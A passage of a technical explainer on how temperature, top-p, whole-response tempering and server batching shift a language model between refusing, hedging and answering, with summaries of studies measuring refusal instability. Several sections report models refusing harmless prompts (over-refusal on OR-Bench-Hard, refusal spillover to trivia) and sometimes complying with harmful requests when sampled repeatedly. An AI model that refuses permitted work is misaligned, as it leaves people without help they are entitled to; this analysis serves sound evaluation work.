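| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 65% |

Direct answers are the most common style in every row here, and the model becomes more consistent as the temperature falls, as most people expect.

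Lowering the temperature makes the style more consistent, but only slowly. At T = 0.5, which many developers would consider cautious, a user who asks twice still gets two different styles half the time. The temperature has to fall to about 0.11 before 99% of responses are direct answers.

### Many openings for one style

In the running example, the first word is "I'm" with probability 0.40, "It" with probability 0.10, and each of ten direct openings with probability 0.05. After "I'm", the next word is "sorry" with probability 0.75 and "not" with probability 0.25. The software applies the temperature at both steps.

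At T = 0.5, the squared probabilities for the first word are 0.16 for "I'm", 0.01 for "It" and 0.025 for the ten other words combined (0.0025 each). Dividing by their total, 0.195, gives probabilities of 82%, 5% and 13%. For the second word, the squares of 0.75 and 0.25 are in the ratio 9 to 1, so "sorry" follows "I'm" 90% of the time. The model therefore refuses in 0.82 × 0.90, or 74%, of its responses.

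| Temperature | Answering directly | Refusing | Hedging | Chance that two tries differ in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 74% | 13% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 17% | 19% | 52% |

The row for T = 1 is the same in both tables because the annotators' style shares are the same. In the rows below it, the tables change in opposite directions. Direct answers and refusals are equally common at a temperature of about 0.82, at roughly 40% each, and refusals are more common at lower temperatures. A company that lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 to make its assistant less erratic would instead raise the refusal rate on this question from 30% to 50%.

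"I'm" is the most probable first word in every row, so the ranking of the tokens has not changed. At T = 1 the direct answers lead because their ten small probabilities add up to more than the probability of "I'm". Squaring the probabilities makes each of the ten so much smaller relative to "I'm" that their sum is no longer larger.

The last column shows that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes the model no more consistent in style. At 0.82 it is slightly less consistent than at 1, with a 64% chance that two tries differ in style. Raising the temperature to 1.5 makes it more consistent, because the direct answers then have nearly two thirds of the probability. Whether a change in temperature makes styles more or less mixed depends on which style was most likely before the change and how many openings that style has.

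The two tables show extreme cases. If 70% of the direct answers began with "Yes" and the others were divided evenly among the nine remaining words, the shares at T = 0.5 would be 42% direct answers, 49% refusals and 9% hedges. If 90% began with "Yes", the shares would be 54%, 39% and 7%. Real prompts probably fall in this range, and the direction of the effect would vary by prompt. The average refusal rate over many contested prompts could therefore look stable across temperatures even if the rates for individual prompts changed a lot. This caveat applies to the measured rates in the next section.

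The rows for T = 1.5 rest on the unrealistic assumption that the model gives no probability to any other opening. A real model gives every token in its vocabulary a little probability, and Aboulalaâ puts the total for implausible tokens at typically a few percent. As an extreme case, suppose that in the single-opening table 3% of the probability were spread evenly over 50,000 implausible tokens. At T = 0.7, the model would begin with one of these tokens about once in 10,000 tries. At T = 1.5, it would do so 72% of the time. Developers who use high temperatures therefore also have to remove the improbable tokens.

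### Tempering whole responses

Software applies temperature to one token at a time because that is easy. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call scaling each token separately myopic and argue that a low temperature should ideally favour complete texts that are highly probable. They propose raising the probability of each whole response to the power 1/T and renormalising once, over all possible responses.

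The effect on answer styles follows from a short derivation. Write a for 1/T. A response y in a style with share w has probability w × p(y|style), where p(y|style) is its probability among the responses in that style. Raising this to the power a and adding up all the responses in the style gives the style's new weight:

Σ_y [w p(y|style)]^a = w^a Σ_y p(y|style)^a = w^a exp((1 − a) H_a)

H_a is the Rényi entropy of order a, which measures how varied the responses in the style are:

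H_a = [1 / (1 − a)] log Σ_y p(y|style)^a

If a style has k equally likely responses, its Rényi entropy is log k for every a, and its weight becomes w^a × k^(1−a). At T = 0.5, this weight is w²/k. Squaring w favours common styles, as in the first table, and dividing by k favours styles with few possible responses.

Below T = 1, the factor 1 − a is negative, so weight shifts from varied styles to uniform ones. Above T = 1, it is positive and weight shifts the other way. At T = 1, the entropy has no effect and each style keeps its share. As the temperature approaches zero, probability concentrates on the single most probable text, which can belong to a minority style if that style's responses are uniform enough.

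To apply the formula to the running example, assume that each opening leads to just one complete response. There are then ten direct answers, one refusal and two hedges, one beginning with "It" and the other with "I'm not". At T = 0.5 the weights are

answering directly: 0.50² / 10 = 0.025

refusing: 0.30² / 1 = 0.09

hedging: 0.20² / 2 = 0.02

Dividing by their total gives 19% direct answers, 67% refusals and 15% hedges. The ordinary method gave 13%, 74% and 13%.

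| Temperature | Whole responses: answer / refuse / hedge | Token by token: answer / refuse / hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 / 67 / 15 | 13 / 74 / 13 |
| 0.7 | 35 / 46 / 19 | 31 / 50 / 19 |
| 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 1.5 | 61 / 20 / 19 | 64 / 17 / 19 |

### Why the two methods differ

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling draws from the tempered distribution over whole texts. The difference comes from the renormalising. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. With the ordinary method, the probability of a response y is

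p(y)^a / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

where Z₁ is the total that the software divides by at the first token, Z₂ the total at the second, and so on. Tempering whole responses divides every response by the same number. The two methods agree only if the product of the Z's is the same for every response, and it usually isn't, because each total after the first depends on the words already chosen.

In the example at T = 0.5, Z₁ is 0.195 for all responses. Z₂ is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 after "I'm", and 1 after any other opening, because each of those has only one continuation. Compared with tempering whole responses, dividing by 0.625 makes every response that begins with "I'm" 1.6 times as likely relative to the others. This increase applies to all of the refusals, half of the hedges and none of the direct answers.

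The refusals gain probability because they share the opening "I'm" with some of the hedges. At the first step, the software squares the combined probability of "I'm", 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, instead of squaring 0.30 and 0.10 separately and adding the results. Shih and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a model choosing among three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". Each has probability 0.3, and irrelevant replies have the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature should make the irrelevant replies rarer and keep the three actions equally likely, but the two that begin with "tap" gain at the expense of "close door". If the irrelevant replies also shared one first token, "tap" would have 78% of the probability at T = 0.5 and "close" only 20%.

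Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove an exact formula for how much the two methods differ at any step. For two candidate tokens, the odds under whole-response tempering divided by the odds under ordinary temperature equal exp((1 − a)(H_a − H_a′)), where H_a and H_a′ are the Rényi entropies of the text that could follow each candidate. In the example, whole-response tempering at T = 0.5 favours "I'm" over "Yes" by 40 to 1, and ordinary temperature favours it by 64 to 1, a ratio of 0.625. The formula gives the same value, because the text after "I'm" has an entropy of 0.47 nats and the text after "Yes" has none.

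So the result of whole-response tempering depends on how much responses vary after the opening, while the result of ordinary temperature does not. This can change the shares of answer styles by far more than the few percentage points in the table. In the earlier case where each style has one opening, if "Sorry" always leads to the same refusal while "Yes" and "It" each lead to 100 equally likely responses, ordinary temperature still gives 66% direct answers at T = 0.5, because the first word settles the style and later words can't change the shares. Tempering whole responses gives 97% refusals and 3% direct answers. An answer of several sentences would usually have far more than 100 possible wordings.

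Chat services use the ordinary method, so variety affects each style's share only up to the word that settles the style. Whole-text tempering takes a lot of computation, since nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly choosing a random point in a draft, generating a new ending from there, and accepting or rejecting the new version based on the two versions' probabilities. Without further training, models using this method came close to the results of reinforcement learning on maths problems and exceeded them on some coding tasks. Tomihari and Sato prove that adjusting only the next-token probabilities can't in general reproduce whole-text tempering, because such a method lacks information about what could follow. They suggest instead training the model on texts sampled with whole-text tempering, so that the extra computation is needed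 only once.

If a model's refusals are more uniform than its answers, a developer who adopted either approach to improve reasoning might find the model refusing many more contested prompts. This is a prediction from the formula, but Karan and Du tested maths, coding, science questions and general instructions, where a stock refusal is rarely a plausible response.

### Top-p sampling

Most chat services combine temperature with a rule that removes improbable tokens. In top-p sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues as nucleus sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from the set. Holtzman and colleagues wanted to remove the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a text.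 Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token response would almost certainly contain at least one of them.

The rule can also remove an entire answer style. With one opening for each style and p = 0.75, the software keeps "Yes" (probability 0.50) and "Sorry" (0.30), because their combined probability of 0.80 exceeds p. It drops "It" and rescales the other two, so the model answers directly 62.5% of the time, refuses 37.5% of the time and never hedges. With p at 0.50 or below, only the direct answers would be left. Changing the temperature can't remove a style unless it is set to zero, because any probability above zero stays above zero at every other temperature.

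According to Aboulalaâ, developers usually set p between 0.9 and 0.95, which would keep all three styles in that case. A style with a 5% or 10% share could still disappear.

In the running example, top-p removes direct answers first because their openings are the least probable. At p = 0.9, the software keeps "I'm", "It" and eight of the ten direct openings, and the shares become 44% direct answers, 33% refusals and 22% hedges. At p = 0.75, it keeps only five direct openings. At the second word, "sorry" alone then reaches the threshold, so hedges beginning with "I'm not" disappear too, and the model refuses 53% of the time. Top-k sampling, an older rule that keeps a fixed number of tokens, has a similar effect. With k = 6, the shares become 29% direct answers, 43% refusals and 29% hedges.

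Software usually applies temperature before top-p, and the order can affect whether a style appears at all. In the single-opening case with T = 0.5 and p = 0.85, temperature raises the combined share of direct answers and refusals from 80% to 89%. That is above the 85% threshold, so top-p removes the hedges. If the software applied top-p first, the combined share would still be 80%, so the hedges would stay and make up 11% of the responses after temperature was applied.

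Sampling settings that each look moderate can have a large combined effect. In the running example, T = 0.7 with p = 0.9 gives 24% direct answers, 55% refusals and 21% hedges, although half of the annotators' responses were direct answers.

### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but according to Anthropic's reference page, results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. The usual explanation is that graphics processors do many additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

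Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from September 2025, argues that this explanation is incomplete. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives bit-for-bit identical results. But the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, changes from one request to the next. For speed, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The logits for a user's prompt can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

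Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". When the lab replaced the software's routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were the same. On a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

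A difference at token 103 comes much too late to change the answer style. To do that, server load would have to change one of the first few words. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) shows when it could. They ran the same text through a small Qwen model, both alone and in batches of 32, and compared the model's top token at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 of them (0.19%), all where the logits of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the text alone a second time as a control, the top token never changed.

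A logit gap of 0.05 makes one token about 5% more probable than the other. The disturbance is eight times larger in bfloat16, a less precise number format common in deployed models. In that format, 99.9% of the disturbances were no larger than 0.375, so two tokens could change places if one was up to about 1.45 times as probable as the other. *MarginGate* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, where changes are rare and occur at near-ties.

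In the running example, "I'm" is eight times as probable as any direct opening, and "sorry" is three times as probable as "not". A disturbance of this size would not change either ranking, so the model would refuse at temperature zero regardless of server load. But if "Yes" had a probability of 0.42 and "I'm" had 0.40, their logits would be only 0.049 apart, and a user could get a direct answer or a refusal depending on how busy the server was.

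A low temperature above zero wouldn't make the model choose consistently between such closely matched words either. At T = 0.1, the ratio of the two words' probabilities rises from 1.05 to 1.63, so the model would still begin with "I'm" about 38% of the time.

Fixing the random seed makes the random draws repeatable, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, it doesn't prevent differences caused by batching. Repeated tests can also miss those differences. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that for texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on their model at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32 but changed more than half of the gaps between the leading tokens in batches of 8 or 16. A model may therefore answer a contested prompt in the same style a hundred times on an idle test server and still switch styles under load. Checking the gap between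 the two most probable openings is more reliable and takes only one run.

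## How often released models switch between refusing, hedging and answering

Released models sometimes switch styles when someone repeats a prompt, but much less often than the matching model in the running example. Most measurements come from small open models and clearly harmful requests, where a minority of prompts account for most of the switching. There is less evidence on larger models and on harmless borderline questions like the one about ibuprofen.

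### Repeated tries on four small models

For the preprint *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model responded to each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted all 70,080 responses into refusals, partial answers and compliance. Partial answers give limited information with caveats or warnings, so the three categories correspond closely to refusing, hedging and answering directly.

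Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got responses in more than one category. Larsen gives each prompt a stability index, which is the share of its responses in the most frequent category. The index is 1 if all 20 responses are in the same category and close to one third if they are spread evenly across the three categories. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of the 20 responses are in the same category.

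| Model | Prompts with more than one category | Unstable prompts | Mean stability index | Refusals among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 | 81.3% |

A model that refuses often can still be inconsistent. Qwen 3 refused far more often than Gemma 3, but it also switched between refusing, hedging and answering on more of the prompts.

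Switching generally increased with temperature. The next table shows the share of prompts that got more than one category of response in five tries at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

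These rates depend on the number of tries. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time and complies otherwise, five tries will include both refusal and compliance 41% of the time, and 20 tries will include both 88% of the time. The chance that two tries differ doesn't depend on how many tries are run, and Larsen's figures allow an estimate of it. For Llama at temperature 1, the mean stability index of 0.926 and the 23.6% in the table imply that two tries at the same prompt differ about 12% to 14% of the time, averaged over all prompts. At temperature zero, they differ about 3% of the time.

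The matching model in the running example had a 62% chance of differing, but that example is a single contested prompt. Most of Larsen's prompts are requests that nearly any annotator would refuse.

### From refusal to full compliance

Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed category. A change from refusing to hedging matters less to a user than a change from refusing to complying. When Larsen used only two categories, 17.8% of prompts changed if partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% changed if they counted as refusals.

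About 13.5% of prompts drew a mix of only refusals and partial answers, and 7.1% drew a mix of only partial answers and full compliance. Another 4.3% drew at least one outright refusal and at least one fully compliant response in 20 tries. This most abrupt kind of inconsistency accounted for only about a sixth of the prompts whose responses switched.

The counts also depend on the judge. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is much lower than the raw agreement because both judges labelled most responses as refusals. In the most common disagreement, the Llama judge labelled 1,580 responses as refusals that Haiku labelled as partial answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed category with the Llama judge and 27.3% with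 Haiku.

When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share that changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Part of this 9.3-point drop comes from removing real switching, because responses that two judges label differently are often borderline.

### Copyright and other borderline requests

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. These 112 prompts had a mean stability index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. They also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. For one such request, the 20 responses were 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant answers. The mean index was 0.862 for hacking, 0.822 for misinformation and 0.990 for self-harm, where none of the 15 prompts was unstable.

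The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values. Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by matching keywords. The copyright, hacking and misinformation figures imply about 132 unstable prompts in total, more than the 125 implied by the highest overall rate in the paper (14.3%, for Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama judge). Some prompts may have matched the keywords of more than one category.

Within each model, prompts with more compliance were also less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen takes this as a sign that models waver on borderline requests. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because models refused most prompts nearly every time, and a prompt they comply with in 10% of tries can't have a stability index above 0.9. The copyright result is better evidence, because reasonable people disagree about whether a request for song lyrics, unlike one for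 bomb instructions, is harmful.

### Refusals at higher temperatures

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* tests whether models keep refusing above temperature 1. It covers seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters and uses 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to answer. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, it drew ten samples at each of three temperatures. Averaged over the models and three datasets, 96.8% of samples were still refusals at T = 1, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2. At T = 2, the rate ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one dataset to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. Some of the lost refusals turned into incoherent text rather than answers.

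The paper proposes a decoding rule that generates a greedy response and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the response keeps matching, the rule returns it. Otherwise, it discards the response and samples a new one at the chosen temperature. At T = 2, the rule preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals. It treats mistaken refusals of harmless prompts the same way as justified refusals, so it preserves both.

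Llama 3.1 8B looks much more consistent in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* than in Larsen's study. Of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding, only 3% drew a coherent non-refusal in any of ten samples at T = 1. Larsen took only five samples per prompt and found a change of category on 23.6% of prompts. The studies used different prompts, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* left out those the model didn't refuse under greedy decoding. It also used two categories instead of three, so a change from hedging to complying didn't count. Its software removed improbable tokens before sampling, while Larsen's kept every token. A single consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, categories and sampling settings behind it.

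A panel of three judge models labelled the responses. To check the labels, three of the paper's authors read 50 responses, and the panel's labels matched their majority label on 45. Pairs of these readers agreed with each other 82% to 90% of the time, so the panel was about as reliable as another person. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the response a refusal and most of the readers did not.

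### Comparing the measurements with the theory

If refusals are worded more uniformly than answers, raising the temperature should shift probability from refusing to answering. Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals are uniform, with 87 of 91 on one set of harmful prompts beginning "I'm sorry, but I". The table shows its sampled responses to all the harmful prompts it refused under greedy decoding.

| Sampled response | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
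|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The stock openings lost about a third of their share, as the theory predicts for the most uniform group of responses. But nearly all of that share went to refusals worded differently, such as "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice", and non-refusals gained only two percentage points. The model has many ways of refusing, and a higher temperature mostly brings out the less common ones. The running example treats all refusals as one uniform group, so it overstates how many of them a higher temperature would turn into answers.

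Removing improbable tokens also protects refusals. Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.97 and a direct answer with probability 0.03. At T = 2, these become 0.85 and 0.15. Qwen2.5 ran with a top-p of 0.8. If the software applied the temperature first, as is usual, it would keep only the refusal's opening, and the model would refuse every time. Without such limits, the text can become incoherent. With Llama 3.1 8B's default settings, 70.5% of responses were incoherent at T = 1.5 and almost all were at T = 2, so *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used a stricter token filter for that model.

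At least under greedy decoding, a response that begins by complying rarely ends as a refusal, so one simplification in the running example holds up well. Only 31 of the seven models' 8,512 greedy refusals opened as if to comply.

Larsen's compliance rates are harder to reconcile with the theory. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, but it should have risen between temperature zero and temperature 1 if refusals were uniform and compliant answers varied. Larsen suggests that high temperatures produce less coherent text that fails to engage with the request. This is possible, because the software did not exclude improbable tokens. However, sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's unaltered probabilities, and chat models usually write coherently at that setting.

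Two other explanations fit the theory. Compliant answers can also have stock openings, such as "Here is". Where such an opening is the most probable, greedy decoding always produces a compliant answer, and raising the temperature produces some refusals. This could easily happen with copyright requests, which had the highest compliance rate. Alternatively, partial answers may have replaced some compliant ones, since the 3.0% counts only full compliance. Choosing between these explanations would require measuring each prompt's opening probabilities and counting all three categories at each temperature.

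### Changes at temperature zero

Responses to between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts changed category even at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. This variation is probably due to how the server batches requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The judge, Haiku, caused some of the apparent changes. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently on different tries. When all five responses to a prompt were identical, Haiku still gave them mixed labels for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 apparent changes at temperature zero were therefore measurement errors.

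*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* suggests that the true rate may be much lower. It tests whether the way a server batches requests changes a model's refusals. Automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of the safety tests, but a closer check of 63 candidates found only 17 genuine changes of behaviour, which lowers the rate to 0.16%. If a similar proportion of Larsen's changes were spurious, most of the switching at temperature zero would come from slight differences in wording that put similar responses in different categories. Larsen could not separate these cases from genuine changes for Qwen 3 or Gemma 3.

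### Larger models and harmless prompts

Most published tests of the largest commercial models run each prompt once and count the refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened several current models this way on 7,664 prompts, of which 5,914 were harmless, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Running each prompt once can't reveal switching, but the screening does show two ways a study of switching could go wrong.

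Counting stock refusal phrases can misstate how often a model refuses. A detector that looks for refusal openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges who read the responses put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the detector's figure was too low, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses more conversationally. GPT-5 mini's first words are therefore a poor guide to the style of its response, unlike those of the open models above.

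Refusals can also come from outside the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the classifier, not from the model's own probabilities or the annotator demonstrations that shaped them.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly prompted models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. Through the programming interface (API), GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, and gave a score in the rest. Even at temperature zero, it refused on some runs and gave a score of about 17 on others. This is a clear case of a current model switching between refusing and answering, but it covers only one prompt. The difference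 between the two rounds may be chance, because 6 refusals in 20 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

In the same study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website and in none through the API, where it gave a score of 25 every time. Anyone who used only one of the two would have found it consistent. The difference may come from the website's system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model.

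System prompts can have a large effect on refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on 141 biology prompts, changing the system prompt shifted refusal rates by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points for models from companies other than Anthropic. The rates for Anthropic's models shifted by only 6.7 points, but they were already near the maximum. A company that uses one model in several products with different system prompts can therefore make the products inconsistent with each other, even if each is consistent.

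*Refusal-Gated Decoding* again has the best repeated measurements for harmless borderline prompts. On 1,000 harmless prompts from one dataset, five of the seven models gave more answers at T = 2 than under greedy decoding, by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Uniform refusals would produce a change in this direction, but the effect is tiny. The other two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave fewer answers, by 7.2 and 1.2 points. Incoherent text counts as a failure to answer in these figures, which could explain part of the decline.

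These figures are averages over prompts, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. They also come from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ordinary medical questions like the ibuprofen example may produce more hedging, which a count of refusals would not include.

### How many tries an evaluation needs

Broadwater points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) that safety benchmarks usually try each prompt only one to three times, often at temperature zero. Such a test can't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that refuses most of the time. When Broadwater sampled the same prompts repeatedly, models with similar benchmark scores had substantially different failure rates.

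Larsen used Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how many tries are enough to find a prompt's most frequent response category. One try matched the majority of all five tries 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. Using three tries at temperature 1 raised the match rate to 94.8%. When results were pooled across temperatures, three tries matched the majority of all 20 tries 95% of the time. For such pooled results, Larsen recommends at least three tries per prompt, and ten for important decisions.

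These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the smaller samples came from the same responses that defined the majority. More importantly, finding the majority category is much easier than measuring how often the model departs from it. The table's second column shows the results for one prompt if the model refuses 90% of the time and complies otherwise, and the third shows them if it refuses 30% of the time.

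| Tries | Chance that all responses have the same style, if the model refuses 90% of the time | Standard error of a 30% refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 46 |
| 3 | 73% | 26 |
| 5 | 59% | 20 |
| 20 | 12% | 10 |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 4.6 |

If a model complies with a prompt one time in ten, it would appear consistent more often than not in a test of five tries. A developer who wants to measure how often a model refuses, hedges or answers a particular prompt needs a hundred tries or more.

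Only two tries per prompt are needed to estimate how often, on average across many prompts, a repeated question gets a different style, because each pair of responses either matches or doesn't. With 876 prompts and a true rate of 12%, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points. This design needs a tenth of the responses that Larsen collected from each model, and its result doesn't depend on an arbitrary number of tries. It can't show which prompts are unstable, so a developer could use it first and then test a smaller set of prompts in depth.

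All these calculations treat the tries as independent. Broadwater does too, but warns that server conditions can make responses resemble each other, which would make the true uncertainty larger. Spreading the tries over different times of day would reduce this problem.

### Whether annotators cause the switching

None of these studies can show that mixed annotator styles caused the switching they measured, because the models' developers don't publish what share of the demonstrations for each kind of prompt used each style. The models also went through preference training after fine-tuning on demonstrations. In the survey experiments by Kolluri and colleagues, preference training left a model further from the human shares than fine-tuning did, so a released model could use each style more or less often than its annotators did, even if the fine-tuned model had matched them exactly.

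The main alternative explanation for this switching is that the model is uncertain about the request. Suppose a single annotator wrote all the demonstrations and always refused to reproduce text still under copyright. A model that could not reliably classify a particular song as in or out of copyright would minimise its loss by giving some probability to refusing and some to answering. When sampled repeatedly, it would switch between the two, just as if two annotators had disagreed.

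Larsen suggests that responses to copyright requests vary because the models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Disagreement among annotators would produce the same pattern, since people also differ about copyright, and both explanations predict stable refusals for self-harm. Larsen's finding that obviously harmful words go with slightly higher stability also fits both explanations, because such words make a request clearer to the model and make annotators more likely to agree.

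A useful first step would be to ask several people to respond to the prompts on which a model switches. Disagreement between annotators would be an unlikely cause if they all chose the same style, but a split would be ambiguous, because an unclear request can both divide people and confuse a model. A stronger test would be to train one model on a single annotator's responses and another on many annotators' responses to the same prompts. Disagreement between annotators couldn't cause any switching in the first model, so the increase in the second would measure how much it adds.

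## Ways to make a model keep to one style

A developer who wants a model to answer the ibuprofen question in the same style every time can change or label the demonstrations, train with a different objective, or change how the software picks tokens. These methods differ in cost and in how much variation they remove. Some can also leave the model with a style that nobody intended.

### Consistent demonstrations

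The most direct remedy is to remove the mixture of styles from the data. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to answer the ibuprofen question directly, and rewrites nine out of ten refusals and hedges as direct answers. The demonstrations are then 95% direct answers, 3% refusals and 2% hedges. If a model matched these proportions, two of its responses to the question would differ in style about 10% of the time, down from 62%.

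To get consistent data from the start, a developer needs precise instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that without them, some annotators at OpenAI who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The paper's method starts from a written policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a response type. A hard refusal briefly apologises and says the model can't help, a soft refusal declines in a way that suits the situation, and compliance gives the user what they asked for. Some categories cover requests that look harmful but are acceptable, such as classifying a hateful text.

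Annotators who follow such a policy can still disagree about which category a request belongs to. They may all accept that the assistant should refuse to give medical advice and should give out the information printed on a packet, but disagree about which of these the ibuprofen question asks for. If 30% of them treat it as medical advice, the model still refuses 30% of the time. The policy therefore needs worked examples of borderline requests. When the policy changes, the developer has to relabel old data or collect new data, which Mu and colleagues describe as expensive.

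Training a model to refuse consistently on one subject can also make it refuse questions on others. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a small Llama model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. Its refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions rose from about zero to about 15%. They prevented this by adding one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal. A developer who standardises the refusals in a dataset therefore also needs examples of similar questions that the model should answer.

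The best-known experiment on consistent demonstrations concerns wording. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three kinds of response to prompts from LIMA, a small set of carefully written human demonstrations. These were the original human responses, a chat model's rewrites of them, and responses the chat model wrote without seeing the human ones. A judge model compared the fine-tuned models' output with GPT-4's. Training on the human responses gave a win rate of 1.93%. The table shows the win rates for the other versions.

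| Chat model that wrote the responses | Rewrites of human responses | Direct responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.64% | 5.67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.96% | 6.25% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.77% | 6.22% |

The rewrites were more uniform than the human responses in vocabulary and layout, and the direct responses were also more uniform in how predictable their content was. GPT-4 rated the human and GPT-3.5 responses about equally helpful and correct, so better content probably doesn't explain the gain. But the judge was a chat model and may simply have favored text that sounds like a chat model's.

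A consistent style did not make up for poor data. On programming questions, Llama 2 13B's direct responses were uniform but scored only 1.85 for helpfulness, compared with 3.29 for human responses. A code model trained on them solved 26.4% of test problems at the first attempt, about the same as with human data (26.6%). Training on GPT-3.5's direct responses raised the figure to 31.0%.

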